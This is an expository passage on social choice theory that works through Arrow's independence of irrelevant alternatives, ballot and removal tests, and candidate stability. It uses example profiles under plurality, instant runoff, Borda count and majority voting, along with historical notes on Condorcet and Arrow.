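# Independence of irrelevant alternatives and candidate stability in social choice theory

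## Rankings, voting rules and three example elections

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision, such as electing a president, settling a committee's policy or judging one state of society better than another. Two families of conditions in the theory concern options that the group does not choose. The older is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Its best-known member comes from the American economist Kenneth Arrow, who around 1950 asked that the collective comparison of two options depend only on how people compare those two. The younger, *candidate stability*, dates from about 2000 and concerns candidates who would lose an election but could change its winner by withdrawing. Voters and journalists use the looser term "spoiler" for a losing candidate who raises much the same worry.

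The study of voting is much older than either condition. In eighteenth-century France, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda argued over how to count votes among several candidates. List's *Social Choice Theory* traces the methods they defended back to two medieval thinkers, Ramon Llull and Nicolas Cusanus. These early writers examined how particular methods behaved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow instead listed properties that a method ought to have and then asked which methods have them.

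### Profiles, slates and two kinds of rule

The options a group chooses among are its *alternatives*, which in an election are the candidates. Each voter ranks all of them from best to worst. This requires that the voter can compare any two alternatives, and that a voter who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. The notation a>b>c means that a is ranked first, b second and c last. Arrow let voters be indifferent between alternatives, but the examples below do not.

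A *profile* lists each voter's ranking of all the alternatives. It records only order, so a voter who adores a and barely tolerates b submits the same a>b as a voter who slightly prefers a. Arrow accepted this limit deliberately because he thought it meaningless to add one person's satisfaction to another's.

Often some alternatives are unavailable because, for example, a candidate dies or withdraws, or a proposal turns out to be illegal. The *slate* is the set of available candidates; other writers call it the agenda or the environment. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow pictured a community that has to choose repeatedly, with some options absent on some occasions. If it behaves as economists expect a rational consumer to, it ranks all the options once and each time chooses the highest-ranked one available.

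Arrow's framework uses a *social welfare function*, a rule that turns each profile into one collective ranking, with ties allowed. A *voting procedure* instead names one winner from each slate for each profile. The term comes from *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* by Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998). They wanted a rule in which both the preferences and the list of entrants could vary, and their definition requires the winner to depend only on how the voters rank the candidates who are running.

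A group with a social welfare function can choose from any slate by taking the highest-ranked candidate on it, given some way to break ties. This method is a voting procedure only if the voters' opinions of absent candidates never affect the choice, and many social welfare functions don't meet this condition. Conversely, some voting procedures match no collective ranking. Suppose that, with the voters' preferences fixed, a procedure picks a from the slate of a and b, b from the slate of b and c, and c from the slate of a and c. A ranking that produced these choices would have to put a above b, b above c and c above a, which is impossible.

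Theorists exclude some plainly bad rules by requiring that there be no *dictator*. Under a social welfare function, a voter is a dictator if, in every profile, the collective ranking places x above y whenever that voter prefers x to y. The definition requires only this agreement, however it comes about. The *Arrow's Theorem* entry describes a committee of three that decides by majority, where one member always adopts the opinions of whoever is sitting closest. That member is never outvoted and so meets the definition, despite having no power. The oddity disappears once voters may hold any rankings, since a dictator must then prevail even when everyone else disagrees.

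The *Pareto condition* requires the collective ranking to place x above y if everyone prefers x to y. *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice* (Ehlers and Weymark, 2001) states this condition and the definition of a dictator for rules that choose from slates. A dictator is a voter whose favourite on the slate always wins, and the Pareto condition forbids choosing a candidate when everybody prefers some other candidate on the same slate. *Unanimity* requires only that a candidate win when every voter ranks that candidate first among those running. The Pareto condition implies unanimity because if everybody's favourite on the slate is b, everybody prefers b to each of the others, so only b can be chosen.

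### Four ways to count

*Plurality* elects the candidate with the most first places and ignores the rest of the ballot. This is why List counts it among the rules that violate the Pareto condition when used to rank candidates. If every voter ranks a>b>c, then b and c tie with no first places, although everyone prefers b to c. Plurality satisfies the condition when used only to pick a winner, because a candidate whom everyone ranks below some rival has no first places.

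*Instant runoff*, also known as ranked-choice voting or the Hare rule, starts from the same first-place counts. A candidate with more than half of the first places wins. Otherwise, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate on it, and the count repeats until someone has a majority.

The *Borda count* awards points by position on each ballot, and the candidate with the highest total wins. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. With n candidates, the scale runs from n−1 down to 0. A candidate therefore earns one point from each voter for each rival that voter ranks lower, so a Borda score is the sum of the votes the candidate would collect in separate two-way contests against all the others. This explains most of the rule's behavior below.

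*Pairwise majority voting* compares candidates two at a time, and the one whom more voters prefer beats the other. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats every other candidate in this way. Condorcet thought such a candidate should win.

We apply these rules to a smaller slate by striking the missing candidates off every ballot and counting what remains. All four rules agree when only two candidates remain, since each then picks the one more voters prefer, but they can disagree when there are three or more. The case for majority rule with two options is strong. As List recounts, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only method that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and responds positively when voters shift towards one side, so that a single switch can break a tie.

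### Profile 1: a divided majority

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | a>b>c |
| 35 | b>a>c |
| 25 | c>b>a |

Plurality elects a, which has 40 first places against 35 for b and 25 for c. But 60 of the 100 voters prefer b to a. These 60 split their first places between b and c, and plurality counts only first places.

Under instant runoff, no candidate has more than 50 first-place votes, so c is eliminated, the 25 ballots for c pass to b, and b wins by 60 to 40. In head-to-head votes, b beats a by 60 to 40 and c by 75 to 25, so b is the Condorcet winner. Candidate a also beats c by 75 to 25. Under the Borda count, a gets 80 points from the first group and 35 from the second, for a total of 115. Candidate b gets 40, 70 and 25 points from the three groups, for a total of 135, and c gets 50. Each candidate's Borda score equals their total votes in the head-to-head contests, which is 60 plus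 75 for b, 40 plus 75 for a, and 25 plus 25 for c.

Three of the rules agree here, but they can also disagree. Brandt, Conitzer and Endriss (2012), in *Computational Social Choice*, describe nine people who must share one drink at lunch. Four Dutchmen rank milk first, then wine, then beer; three Germans rank beer first, then wine, then milk; and two Frenchmen rank wine first, then beer, then milk. Plurality chooses milk. Instant runoff eliminates wine, which has only two first places, and then chooses beer over milk by 5 votes to 4. Wine is the Condorcet winner, since it would beat milk by 5 to 4 and beer by 6 to 3. Instant runoff can eliminate a Condorcet winner early when most voters rank it second.

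### Profile 2: a majority favourite who loses

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | a>c>b |
| 55 | b>a>c |

Here b has 55 of the 100 first places. Plurality elects b, instant runoff elects b in the first round, and b beats each rival 55 to 45.

The Borda count elects a, who gets 90 points from the first group and 55 from the second, for a total of 145. Candidate b gets 110 and c gets 45. In two-way votes, b beats both a and c by 55 to 45, but a beats c by 100 to 0 because every voter ranks a above c. Under the Borda count, that larger win over the weakest candidate more than makes up for a's loss to b.

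Everyone prefers a to c, so the Pareto condition bars c from winning. Unanimity bars nobody in this profile, as the voters have no common favourite. If c is removed from the ballots, the Borda count gives b 55 points and a 45, so b wins. But a group following Arrow's picture, having already used the Borda count to rank all three, would still choose a from the slate of a and b, because a is higher on its list. "Borda count" can therefore describe two ways of choosing from a slate, and whether c's departure changes the winner depends on which one the group uses. Only recounting without c is a voting procedure as defined above, because with a fixed list, voters' opinions of c can affect the choice between a and b even when c is absent. If the 45 voters had instead ranked a>b>c, b would lead that list by 155 points to 145, although nobody's preference between a and b would have changed.

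The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through an example Condorcet gave in 1785 that is harder for defenders of Borda's method to answer. Among its 81 voters, candidate A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, but the Borda scores are 101 for A, 109 for B and 33 for C. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 firsts and 31 seconds, so changing the points puts A ahead of B only if a second place is worth more than a first.

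### Profile 3: a majority cycle

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a>b>c |
| 2 | b>c>a |
| 3 | c>a>b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each candidate beats one rival by 2 to 1 and loses to the other by 2 to 1, so there is no Condorcet winner. This is a *majority cycle*, and it gives no collective ranking. The *Condorcet paradox* is that such a cycle can arise even when each voter ranks the candidates consistently. Arrow opened his 1950 article with the same three rankings, using disarmament, cold war and hot war as the alternatives.

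The other rules also leave the candidates tied. Each candidate has one first place, so plurality gives a tie and instant runoff has no basis for eliminating one before the others. Each also has 3 Borda points. Replacing a with b, b with c and c with a on every ballot gives the same three ballots, cast by different voters, so any rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must leave the three tied. A voting procedure must still name one winner, so it needs a tie-break, such as alphabetical order, that favours some candidate or voter.

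In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority preferences cannot cycle if the alternatives can be placed on a line, such as from left to right, so that each voter has a favourite point and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. Profile 1 meets this condition with b in the middle. Profile 3 does not meet it in any order, because the middle candidate could never come last on a ballot, and each candidate comes last on at least one.

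Some theorists treat a cycle as a tie, and the mathematician Donald Saari uses this idea to defend the Borda count. He divided Condorcet's 81 voters into three groups. Thirty of them form a cycle like Profile 3, with ten voters for each ranking, and three more form a cycle running the other way. If those 33 cancel out, 48 voters remain, of whom 28 rank B first and A second and 20 rank A first and B second, which makes B the natural winner. Condorcet's defenders can reply that more voters overall still prefer A to B, and that it is strange to decide between two candidates by dropping ballots that balance in a three-way comparison. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no rule can always elect the Condorcet winner and also always keep the same winner when a balanced cycle of this kind is added to the ballots.

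Much of that dispute is about how far the third candidate's position should affect the choice between the other two, and all three profiles raise this issue. In Profile 1, plurality elects a when c runs, but without c the same voters elect b by 60 to 40. In Profile 2, the Borda count, recalculated for each slate, also switches from a to b when c leaves, although c was nobody's first choice. Profile 3 gives less hope that a better counting method would prevent this. If a tie-break elects a, removing the losing candidate b lets c beat a by 2 to 1. The same happens, with the names changed, if b or c wins.

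The 45 voters in Profile 2 who rank c above b would accept even an option that everyone finds worse than a in order to avoid b. It may seem obvious that c should have no influence, but a rule that ignores c's place on the ballots also ignores this information about b. When, if ever, should an option that a group does not choose affect which one it does choose?

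## Arrow's independence condition stated exactly

Under Arrow's independence condition, voters' opinions of c do not affect the collective ranking of a and b. If every voter ranks a against b the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking must also order a and b the same way in both, even if some voters rank c differently.

### The pairwise form

To put this in symbols, let f be a social welfare function and R a profile, so that f(R) is the collective ranking that f produces from R. Strike every alternative except x and y off the ballots in R, and call what remains R|{x, y}. Do the same to the collective ranking and call the result f(R)|{x, y}. The standard statement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, covers all alternatives x and y and all profiles R and R′ that the rule accepts:

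> If R|{x, y} = R′|{x, y}, then f(R)|{x, y} = f(R′)|{x, y}.

In Profile 3, the three voters rank a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b. Suppose they had instead ranked b>a>c, c>a>b and b>c>a. Every voter has moved b, but voter 1 still prefers a to c, and voters 2 and 3 still prefer c to a. A rule that satisfies the condition must therefore rank a and c the same way in both profiles. It may rank a and b differently, because all three voters have reversed their preference between them.

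A single election cannot violate the condition, because a violation requires two profiles, at least one of which is usually hypothetical.

The condition greatly restricts a rule. With three voters, three alternatives and ties allowed, each voter has 13 possible rankings, which makes 2,197 profiles. An unconstrained rule can assign a collective ranking to each profile separately. Under Arrow's independence, the collective ranking of a and b depends only on whether each voter prefers a, prefers b or is indifferent, which gives 27 patterns. With one entry for each pattern and three pairs of alternatives, 81 entries determine the collective ranking for all 2,197 profiles. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) bases its proof on this fact, treating a rule as a set of separate comparison functions, one for each pair.

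Arrow concluded that under this condition every method of social choice is a kind of voting, in a broad sense of the word. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, proves that a social welfare function satisfies the condition if and only if it works by voting on each pair of alternatives separately. The voting need not be by simple majority. For a given pair, the winning groups might be all those with at least two thirds of the voters, or all those that include one particular person, and they can differ from pair to pair.

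### Condition 3: choosing from a slate

Arrow's own version, Condition 3 of his 1950 article, is stated for two voters. It compares two sets of rankings and requires society to make the same choice from a set S of alternatives in both if each voter orders the members of S the same way in both. *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) extends this to any number of voters. In the wording that Blin quotes, S is called an "environment" and C(S) is the choice from it. C(S) contains the members of S that the collective ranking places highest, so it has more than one member if several tie for first.

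Arrow wrote of "a given environment", which could mean one particular slate or every slate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* point out that the impossibility theorem needs the second reading. The first can make the condition empty, because if the slate contains all the alternatives, two profiles that agree on it are identical, and every rule gives them the same result.

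Read as covering every slate, Condition 3 is equivalent to the pairwise form. The proof has two short halves.

Suppose Condition 3 holds and two profiles agree on x and y. The pair {x, y} is a slate, so the choice from it is the same in both profiles. That choice is x alone if the collective ranking places x above y, y alone if it places y above x, and both if they tie. The two profiles therefore give the same collective ordering of x and y.

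Now assume the pairwise form, and take two profiles that agree on a slate S. They agree on every pair within S, so the two collective rankings order every such pair alike. The rankings are therefore identical on S, and the same members rank highest within S.

Both halves assume that society chooses from every slate by consulting one collective ranking. Plurality violates this assumption when first places are recounted for each slate. The recount uses only preferences among the candidates who are running, so it meets the wording of Condition 3 for every slate. But in Profile 1 it chooses a from all three candidates and b from the slate of a and b, and no single ranking produces both choices. Arrow's independence condition applies to a different method, which ranks all the candidates once by their number of first places.

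### Testing rules by changing ballots

In Profile 1, let the 25 voters who rank c first move c down to second place.

| Voters | Profile 1 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | a>b>c | a>b>c |
| 35 | b>a>c | b>a>c |
| 25 | c>b>a | b>c>a |

The 25 voters still prefer b to a, as they did before, and no other voter has changed their ranking. Plurality ranked a above b before the change, by 40 first places to 35, and ranks b above a after it, by 60 to 40. The collective order of a and b has reversed although no voter's order of the two has, so plurality violates Arrow's independence condition.

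Instant runoff elects b both times, but a single pair of profiles can show that a rule violates the condition. The economist Maskin gives such a pair in *A Modified Version of Arrow's IIA Condition*, using a stylized version of the 2016 US Republican primaries. In the first profile, 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Cruz last; 35% rank Cruz, then Kasich, then Trump; and 25% rank Kasich, then Trump, then Cruz. Kasich has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and Trump then beats Cruz by 65 to 35. If the 35% move Cruz from first to last, Kasich wins immediately with 60% of first places. Every voter still ranks Trump against Kasich as before, but the rule has reversed their order. Maskin's own example uses a runoff between the top two candidates, which is equivalent to instant runoff when there are only three.

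Under the Borda count, the 45 voters in Profile 2 who rank a>c>b can reverse the order of a and b by moving c to the bottom, which turns a's lead of 145 to 110 into a deficit of 145 to 155. A voter who ranks a and b next to each other puts the preferred one ahead by one point, and a voter who ranks c between them puts it ahead by two. The 45 voters therefore put a ahead by 90 points at first, which outweighs the 55 points by which the other voters favour b. After moving c, they put a ahead by only 45. With three candidates, c can affect the Borda order of a and b only through whether voters rank it between them. The Borda scores don't show whether a wider gap on the ballot reflects a stronger preference.

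A single voter can change the winner by misreporting a ranking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one person ranks a>b>c>d and two others rank b>a>c>d. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to fourth place, b beats a by 8 to 7. If the first person, who prefers a, falsely ranks b last, b falls to 6 points and a wins with 7.

### Why majority voting passes and still fails to rank

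Pairwise majority voting ranks x at least as high as y if at least as many voters prefer x to y as prefer y to x. The rule uses only voters' preferences between x and y, so a change in their opinions of c cannot affect the ranking of a and b.

In Profile 3, however, the comparisons form a cycle, with a above b, b above c and c above a. Pairwise majority voting does not always return a ranking, so strictly speaking it is not a social welfare function. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) therefore states the condition for a wider class of rules, whose output can be any set of pairwise comparisons, consistent or not. Majority voting satisfies the condition in this wider sense. The equivalence with Condition 3 cannot be used here, because in a cycle no alternative is at least as high as all the others, so the choice from the full slate is empty.

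An obvious repair is to rank the candidates by how many head-to-head contests each one wins, an idea that goes back to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century. This always gives a ranking, with ties, but it breaks Arrow's independence. In Profile 3 each candidate wins one contest, so all three tie. Suppose voter 2 changes from b>c>a to b>a>c. Now a beats both b and c, while b still has one win, so a ranks above b. The tie between them is broken although voter 2 still prefers b to a and the other two ballots are unchanged. A candidate's number of wins depends on every rival, so the collective ranking of a and b can depend on how voters rank c.

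### What the condition requires and what it leaves open

Arrow's independence condition applies to the whole collective ranking, including the order of two losing candidates. In Profile 1, suppose 15 of the 35 voters who rank b>a>c switch to a>b>c. Plurality elects a both before and after, but b's first places drop from 35 to 20 while c keeps 25, so b falls from second to third. No voter has changed their ranking of b relative to c, so plurality violates the condition even though the winner is the same. This matters if the group keeps the collective ranking as a "contingency plan", in Maskin's phrase. If a drops out, b takes office under the old ranking and c under the new one.

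Arrow's independence condition allows social judgments to depend on facts other than preferences. Suppose Peter is very rich and Paul is destitute, and consider giving a little of Peter's money to Paul. Paul favors the transfer and Peter opposes it. If their fortunes were reversed, Paul would still favor a transfer from Peter to him, and Peter would still oppose it. A social welfare function can approve the transfer to the poor man and reject the transfer to the rich one without violating the condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The two transfers are different pairs of alternatives, and the condition requires only that the verdict on each stay the same as long as Peter's and Paul's preferences about that transfer do.

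*Strong neutrality* would forbid this. It requires that if every voter ranks x and y in one profile just as they rank z and w in the same profile or another, the collective ranking orders x and y just as it orders z and w. Arrow's independence is the special case in which the two pairs are the same, so strong neutrality implies it. The converse is false. A rule that always returns a>b>c satisfies Arrow's independence, because its ordering of each pair never changes. But since it places a above b when everyone prefers a, strong neutrality requires it to place b above a when everyone prefers b, and it does not. Arrow discussed such constant rules as the "Platonic" case, in which the social good does not depend on what anyone wants, and excluded them by a separate condition.

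Plain *neutrality*, which is weaker than strong neutrality, means that "the labels of alternatives play no role" (*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, 2026). Renaming the candidates on every ballot renames them the same way in the result. Neither neutrality nor Arrow's independence implies the other; for example, the Borda count is neutral but violates independence.

For a rule that accepts every profile, neutrality and Arrow's independence together imply strong neutrality. Suppose that each voter ranks x and y in one profile just as they rank z and w in a second. Rename the alternatives in the first profile so that x becomes z and y becomes w. By neutrality, the rule orders z and w in the renamed profile as it ordered x and y in the original. The renamed profile agrees with the second profile on z and w, so by Arrow's independence the rule orders them the same way in both.

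A common misstatement of the condition is that if each voter holds x to be at least as good as y in one profile exactly when that voter does so in another, then the collective ranking places x at least as high as y in the first profile exactly when it does so in the second. This treats indifference between x and y the same as a strict preference for x, because in both cases the voter holds x to be at least as good as y.

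The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a society that adopts a reform if everyone strictly prefers it but keeps the status quo if everyone is indifferent. Arrow's independence permits this policy, although the misstated condition rules it out. Even majority voting violates the misstated condition. Suppose one voter prefers y to x and another is indifferent, so that y wins. If the indifferent voter comes to prefer x, the vote is tied, so x is now ranked at least as high as y. Neither voter has changed their answer to whether x is at least as good as y, but the collective answer has changed from no to yes. Arrow's independence cannot be violated in this election because there is no third candidate for the result to depend on.

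Arrow's text avoids the error because x and y range over all members of S, so each pair is covered in both directions. Blin describes the pairwise condition correctly in words, but the accompanying formula, read literally, contains the error. When voters and society have only strict rankings, the two versions are equivalent, because anyone who does not prefer x to y must prefer y to x. *Arrow's Theorem Through a Fixpoint Argument* (2019) can therefore use the one-way wording safely.

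### From Condorcet to Arrow

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Iain McLean (2003) found a first statement of the condition in Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785. But McLean's *Precursors to Public Choice* (2019) calls the 1785 passage "deeply obscure" and places the clear version in 1788, when Condorcet applied the example with 81 voters to three candidates named Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter is the Condorcet winner, but Paul wins the Borda count. Condorcet objected that Borda's method mixes the votes comparing Peter with Paul and the votes comparing either of them with Jack, and so "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgement".

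Changing the ballots confirms Condorcet's point. If all 81 voters rank Jack last and keep their order of Peter and Paul, Peter gets 122 points and Paul 121, so Jack's position alone had put Paul ahead.

According to Blin, Condorcet arrived at the idea by reading a ballot of x>y>z as three separate statements: that x is better than y, that y is better than z, and that x is better than z. An election between two candidates uses only statements about those two, and Condorcet wanted to compare each pair in the same way when more candidates run. Blin also argues that the main motive was to prevent voters from gaining by misreporting their preferences. The words that McLean quotes from 1788 concern error, not dishonesty, but voters did misreport their preferences in practice. The Institut de France, the successor to the old Academy of Sciences, adopted Borda's method for electing members in 1796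 and dropped it in 1800. Pierre Daunou, an associate of Condorcet, recorded that voters had learned to put their favourite's most dangerous rivals at the bottom of their lists. Borda is said to have replied to such complaints that his method was only for honest men.

Later writers on voting mostly overlooked the objection. McLean credits Edward Huntington with rediscovering its importance in 1938, a decade before Arrow presented an early version of the 1950 article to the Econometric Society. Arrow did not know of Condorcet's work at the time. In 1990, McLean sent him a translation of the 1788 passage. Arrow was surprised that Condorcet had anticipated him by almost two centuries, but pointed out that Condorcet had never formalized the condition.

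## Changing the ballots and removing a candidate are different tests

Arrow illustrated his independence condition in 1950 with an election in which every voter ranks all the candidates and then one candidate dies. He wrote that the officials should surely cross the dead candidate's name off every list and work out the winner from the names that remain. Otherwise, the result could depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day.

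The story does not fit Arrow's condition, which compares two profiles and so applies only when somebody's preferences change. In the story, a candidate's death changes the slate but leaves the preference profile the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, voters would most naturally still prefer the candidate they had lost.

A *ballot test* keeps the slate of candidates fixed and changes voters' opinions of candidates who are not on it. A voting rule passes if its choice from the slate stays the same, a requirement also known as *independence of infeasible alternatives*. A *removal test* keeps every voter's preferences fixed and takes a losing candidate off the slate. A rule passes if the winner stays the same.

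### Arrow's Borda example

Arrow followed the story with an example in which three voters rank four candidates, and the group awards 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place. Voters 1 and 2 rank x>y>z>w, and voter 3 ranks z>w>x>y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, ahead of z with 8, y with 7 and w with 5. If the group deletes y and counts again with 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie on 7. Arrow objected that deleting y should not turn x's outright win into a tie, especially as every voter ranks y below x.

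This is a removal test, because no voter has changed a preference. It becomes a ballot test if y stays in the election and voters 1 and 2 move y from second place to last. Then x and z have 10 points each. All three voters rank x against z as they did before, but the collective ranking has changed from x above z to a tie. The Borda count, used to rank all the candidates, therefore violates Arrow's condition, although Arrow's own example doesn't show it.

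Both versions end in a tie because, when every voter ranks y last, each of the other candidates gains one point per voter from being above y, so the gaps between them are the same as if y had never stood. Plurality and instant runoff behave the same way, since a candidate whom everyone ranks last takes no first places from the others. Under these rules, if removing a candidate changes the winner, so does moving that candidate to the bottom of every ballot.

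With three candidates, an example that fails the ballot-change test can also be converted into one that fails the removal test. Suppose that moving c on some ballots changes the winner from a to b, while every voter ranks a against b as before. A direct contest between a and b has the same winner for both sets of ballots. That winner must differ from the three-way winner for one of the sets, and for that set removing c changes the winner. This close connection may explain why writers so often treat the two tests as one.

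### Was Arrow confused?

In 1973 the Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson argued that Arrow had confused his own condition with a different one. Blin credits Hansson and the economist Charles Plott with noticing that the example of the dead candidate is unrelated to Arrow's condition, and suggests that "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a more accurate name. On this view, the example is about how choices from different slates should fit together, which Condition 3 does not restrict.

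Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in the Theory of Voting* (1991). They argued that he had in mind a stronger requirement, which they call regularity and which implies Condition 3. He could not express it in his framework because the list of alternatives was fixed.

Arrow's remark about the date of death shows how such a defence can work. If c dies before the poll, voters rank only a and b, so the result can depend only on those rankings. Arrow wanted the same result if c dies after the poll, so that result must also depend only on how voters rank a against b. If every voter ranks a against b the same way in two profiles, the choice between a and b must then be the same in both, wherever voters rank c. This is Condition 3 for the slate of survivors, and since any of the candidates might die, the argument covers every slate.

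Under plurality, the winner can depend on whether a candidate dies before or after the poll. In Profile 1, if c dies after the poll and the officials discard the votes for c, a wins by 40 to 35. If c dies before the poll, c's supporters vote for b, who wins by 60 to 40. Arrow's proposal to strike out the name and count again elects b in both cases, but it needs ballots that record more than a first choice.

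Arrow also separated the two ideas later in the same part of the article. He wrote that Condition 3 assumes "a fixed set of alternatives" and concerns changes in individual values. He attributed consistency between choices from different sets to Condition 1, which requires a collective ranking for every admissible profile. It seems unlikely that he had simply missed the difference.

The charge has more force against the Borda example. The argument about the date compares a death before the poll with a death after it, and c is gone in both cases, so it gives no reason to think that the winner with c alive should still win once c is dead. Arrow assumes this when he complains that x loses the win if y is deleted.

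Blin considers another way to defend the story, by supposing that preferences depend on the slate. A candidate's departure would then change the profile, so comparing profiles would make sense. Blin illustrates this with an example adapted from Luce and Raiffa's book on game theory. A diner who knows nothing about the restaurant asks for steak when the menu offers steak and spaghetti. On learning that lobster is also available, the diner takes this as a sign of a good kitchen and asks for spaghetti, which is what they really like.

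The example doesn't test Arrow's condition if the lobster changes the diner's preference between steak and spaghetti, because the condition covers only cases in which that preference stays the same. It is a bigger problem for the removal test, because taking lobster off the menu changes the choice from spaghetti to steak, and the diner is not being foolish. Defenders of the test can reply that the diner learned about the food from the menu, so the diner's preferences did not stay fixed.

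### Several conditions with one name

In 1973 the economist Paramesh Ray distinguished several conditions that had all been called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". According to Blin, Ray compared Arrow's condition with those that Radner and Marschak used in economics and Luce used in psychology. Most of the conditions other than Arrow's concern what happens when the set of options shrinks.

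The simplest such condition is *contraction consistency*. If preferences stay fixed, an option chosen from a slate must also be chosen from any smaller part of that slate that contains it. The statistician Herman Chernoff proposed it for decisions under uncertainty, and many economists know it as Amartya Sen's property alpha. For a rule that picks a single winner, it is the removal test applied to every slate. Strong candidate stability requires only that the winner stay the same when a loser withdraws from the full slate of potential candidates.

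John Nash used the same idea in 1950 in his theory of bargaining. Two people have a set of possible agreements and a fixed outcome if they fail to agree. If they would settle on one agreement from the full set, they must still settle on it when some of the others are removed. Dasgupta and Maskin (2019), in *Elections and Strategic Voting*, adopt this version for elections. They require a winner to remain the winner when losing candidates leave the ballot, and note that Arrow's axiom and Nash's are not equivalent despite sharing a name.

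*Arrow's choice axiom*, which Arrow proposed in 1959, is a separate condition from his 1950 one. Let C(T) be the set of options chosen from a slate T, and let S be a smaller slate taken from T. The axiom requires that

> C(S) = C(T) ∩ S, whenever C(T) ∩ S is not empty.

Under Arrow's choice axiom, the choice from the smaller slate, C(S), is whatever part of the original choice is still available. Contraction consistency requires only that C(S) include that part, so the two conditions can differ when there are ties. In Arrow's four-candidate example, x wins alone before y is removed and ties with z afterwards. This satisfies contraction consistency, since x still wins, but violates Arrow's choice axiom, since z now wins too.

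Contraction consistency and Arrow's choice axiom are equivalent when there is always a single winner. Suppose w is the only choice from T, and w is also in S. Contraction consistency requires the choice from S to include w, so w must be the only winner there too, which is also what Arrow's choice axiom requires. If w is not in S, neither condition applies. *A Comment on Nash's Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Assumption for Choice Problems* (1995) notes the equivalence between Arrow's choice axiom and Nash's assumption for single-valued choice. So for single winners, Chernoff's condition, Nash's assumption and Arrow's choice axiom are the same removal test, but Arrow's 1950 condition is not equivalent to them.

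The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives in 1959 for choices that involve chance, as when a person offered the same options repeatedly doesn't always take the same one. Luce's condition requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and choosing y to be the same on every slate that contains both. If a diner orders steak 50% of the time, fish 30% and pasta 20%, then when pasta runs out the ratio of steak to fish must stay at 5 to 3, so the diner orders steak 62.5% of the time and fish 37.5%. The condition amounts to giving each option a fixed positive weight and choosing it with a probability proportional to that weight. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) start from this rule to describe a decision maker who is imprecise in a rational way.

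Luce's condition can also fail for understandable reasons. Suppose a group picks one ballot at random and elects the candidate at the top. In Profile 1, a wins with probability 40% and b with probability 35%, a ratio of 8 to 7. Without c, Luce's condition would require about 53% for a and 47% for b. The lottery actually gives 40% and 60%, because every ballot with c at the top has b next. A standard objection to the condition in the study of individual choice is similar. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. Adding an identical blue bus should not make the traveller less likely to drive, but if the two buses are equally popular, Luce's condition gives each option a third.

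Luce's condition becomes the removal test when chance plays no part. It implies that the probability of choosing x from S equals the conditional probability of choosing x from T, given that the choice from T falls in S. So if w is certain to win from T and remains in S, w is certain to win from S.

### One Borda count or two

Neither the ballot test nor the removal test implies the other, as two ways of using the Borda count together prove. A group can *rank once*, keeping the same scores for every slate, or *recount* the ballots without the absent candidates.

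The table shows both methods applied to Profile 2, where 45 voters rank a>c>b and 55 rank b>a>c, and then to the same ballots after the 45 voters move c to last place.

| Slate and ballots | Rank once | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c, original ballots | a, by 145 to 110 over b | a, by 145 to 110 over b |
| a and b, original ballots | a, by 145 to 110 | b, by 55 to 45 |
| a and b, after 45 voters move c to last | b, by 155 to 145 | b, by 55 to 45 |

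The first two rows show the removal test. Ranking once elects a whether or not c is available, but recounting switches from a to b when c is removed. The last two rows show the ballot test for the slate of a and b. No voter's preference between a and b changes, but ranking once switches from a to b, while recounting elects b both times.

Ranking once passes the removal test in every profile, because the slate member who is highest on a fixed list is still highest after others leave. Recounting passes the ballot test in every profile, because it uses only the ballots as they stand after the group strikes out absent candidates. A rule can therefore satisfy either condition without the other.

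When c is running, moving c on the ballots can change the winner under either method. In Profile 2, if the 45 voters move c to last, b wins the three-way recount as well. This doesn't violate independence of infeasible alternatives, because c is on the slate and the condition allows the choice to depend on how voters rank all the candidates on the slate. Arrow's independence is stricter because it also applies to the collective ranking of a and b while c is running.

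### What Arrow's theorem implies about losing candidates

By the same argument, every social welfare function, not just Borda scoring, passes the removal test if the group ranks the candidates once and always takes the highest one available. For example, a hiring committee that ranks three applicants and works down the list has no reason to score the others again if the third applicant withdraws.

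In public elections, by contrast, if a candidate withdraws early enough, officials usually leave that name off the ballot and count the votes cast for the others. They don't consult a ranking that included the absent candidate. This is recounting, so the removal test is the one that public elections can fail.

Arrow's theorem, which the next section proves, states that with at least three alternatives, no social welfare function that accepts every profile can satisfy the Pareto condition and Arrow's independence without having a dictator. The independence condition is a ballot test, and the functions the theorem is about always pass the removal test. This complicates a common account of the theorem. Pierczyński and Szufa (2024), in *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances*, take it to mean that under every reasonable rule, removing a losing candidate may change the result. Usher (2017), in *Interpreting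 Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, considers it to be really about the spoiler problem, in which a candidate who cannot win switches the outcome between two others.

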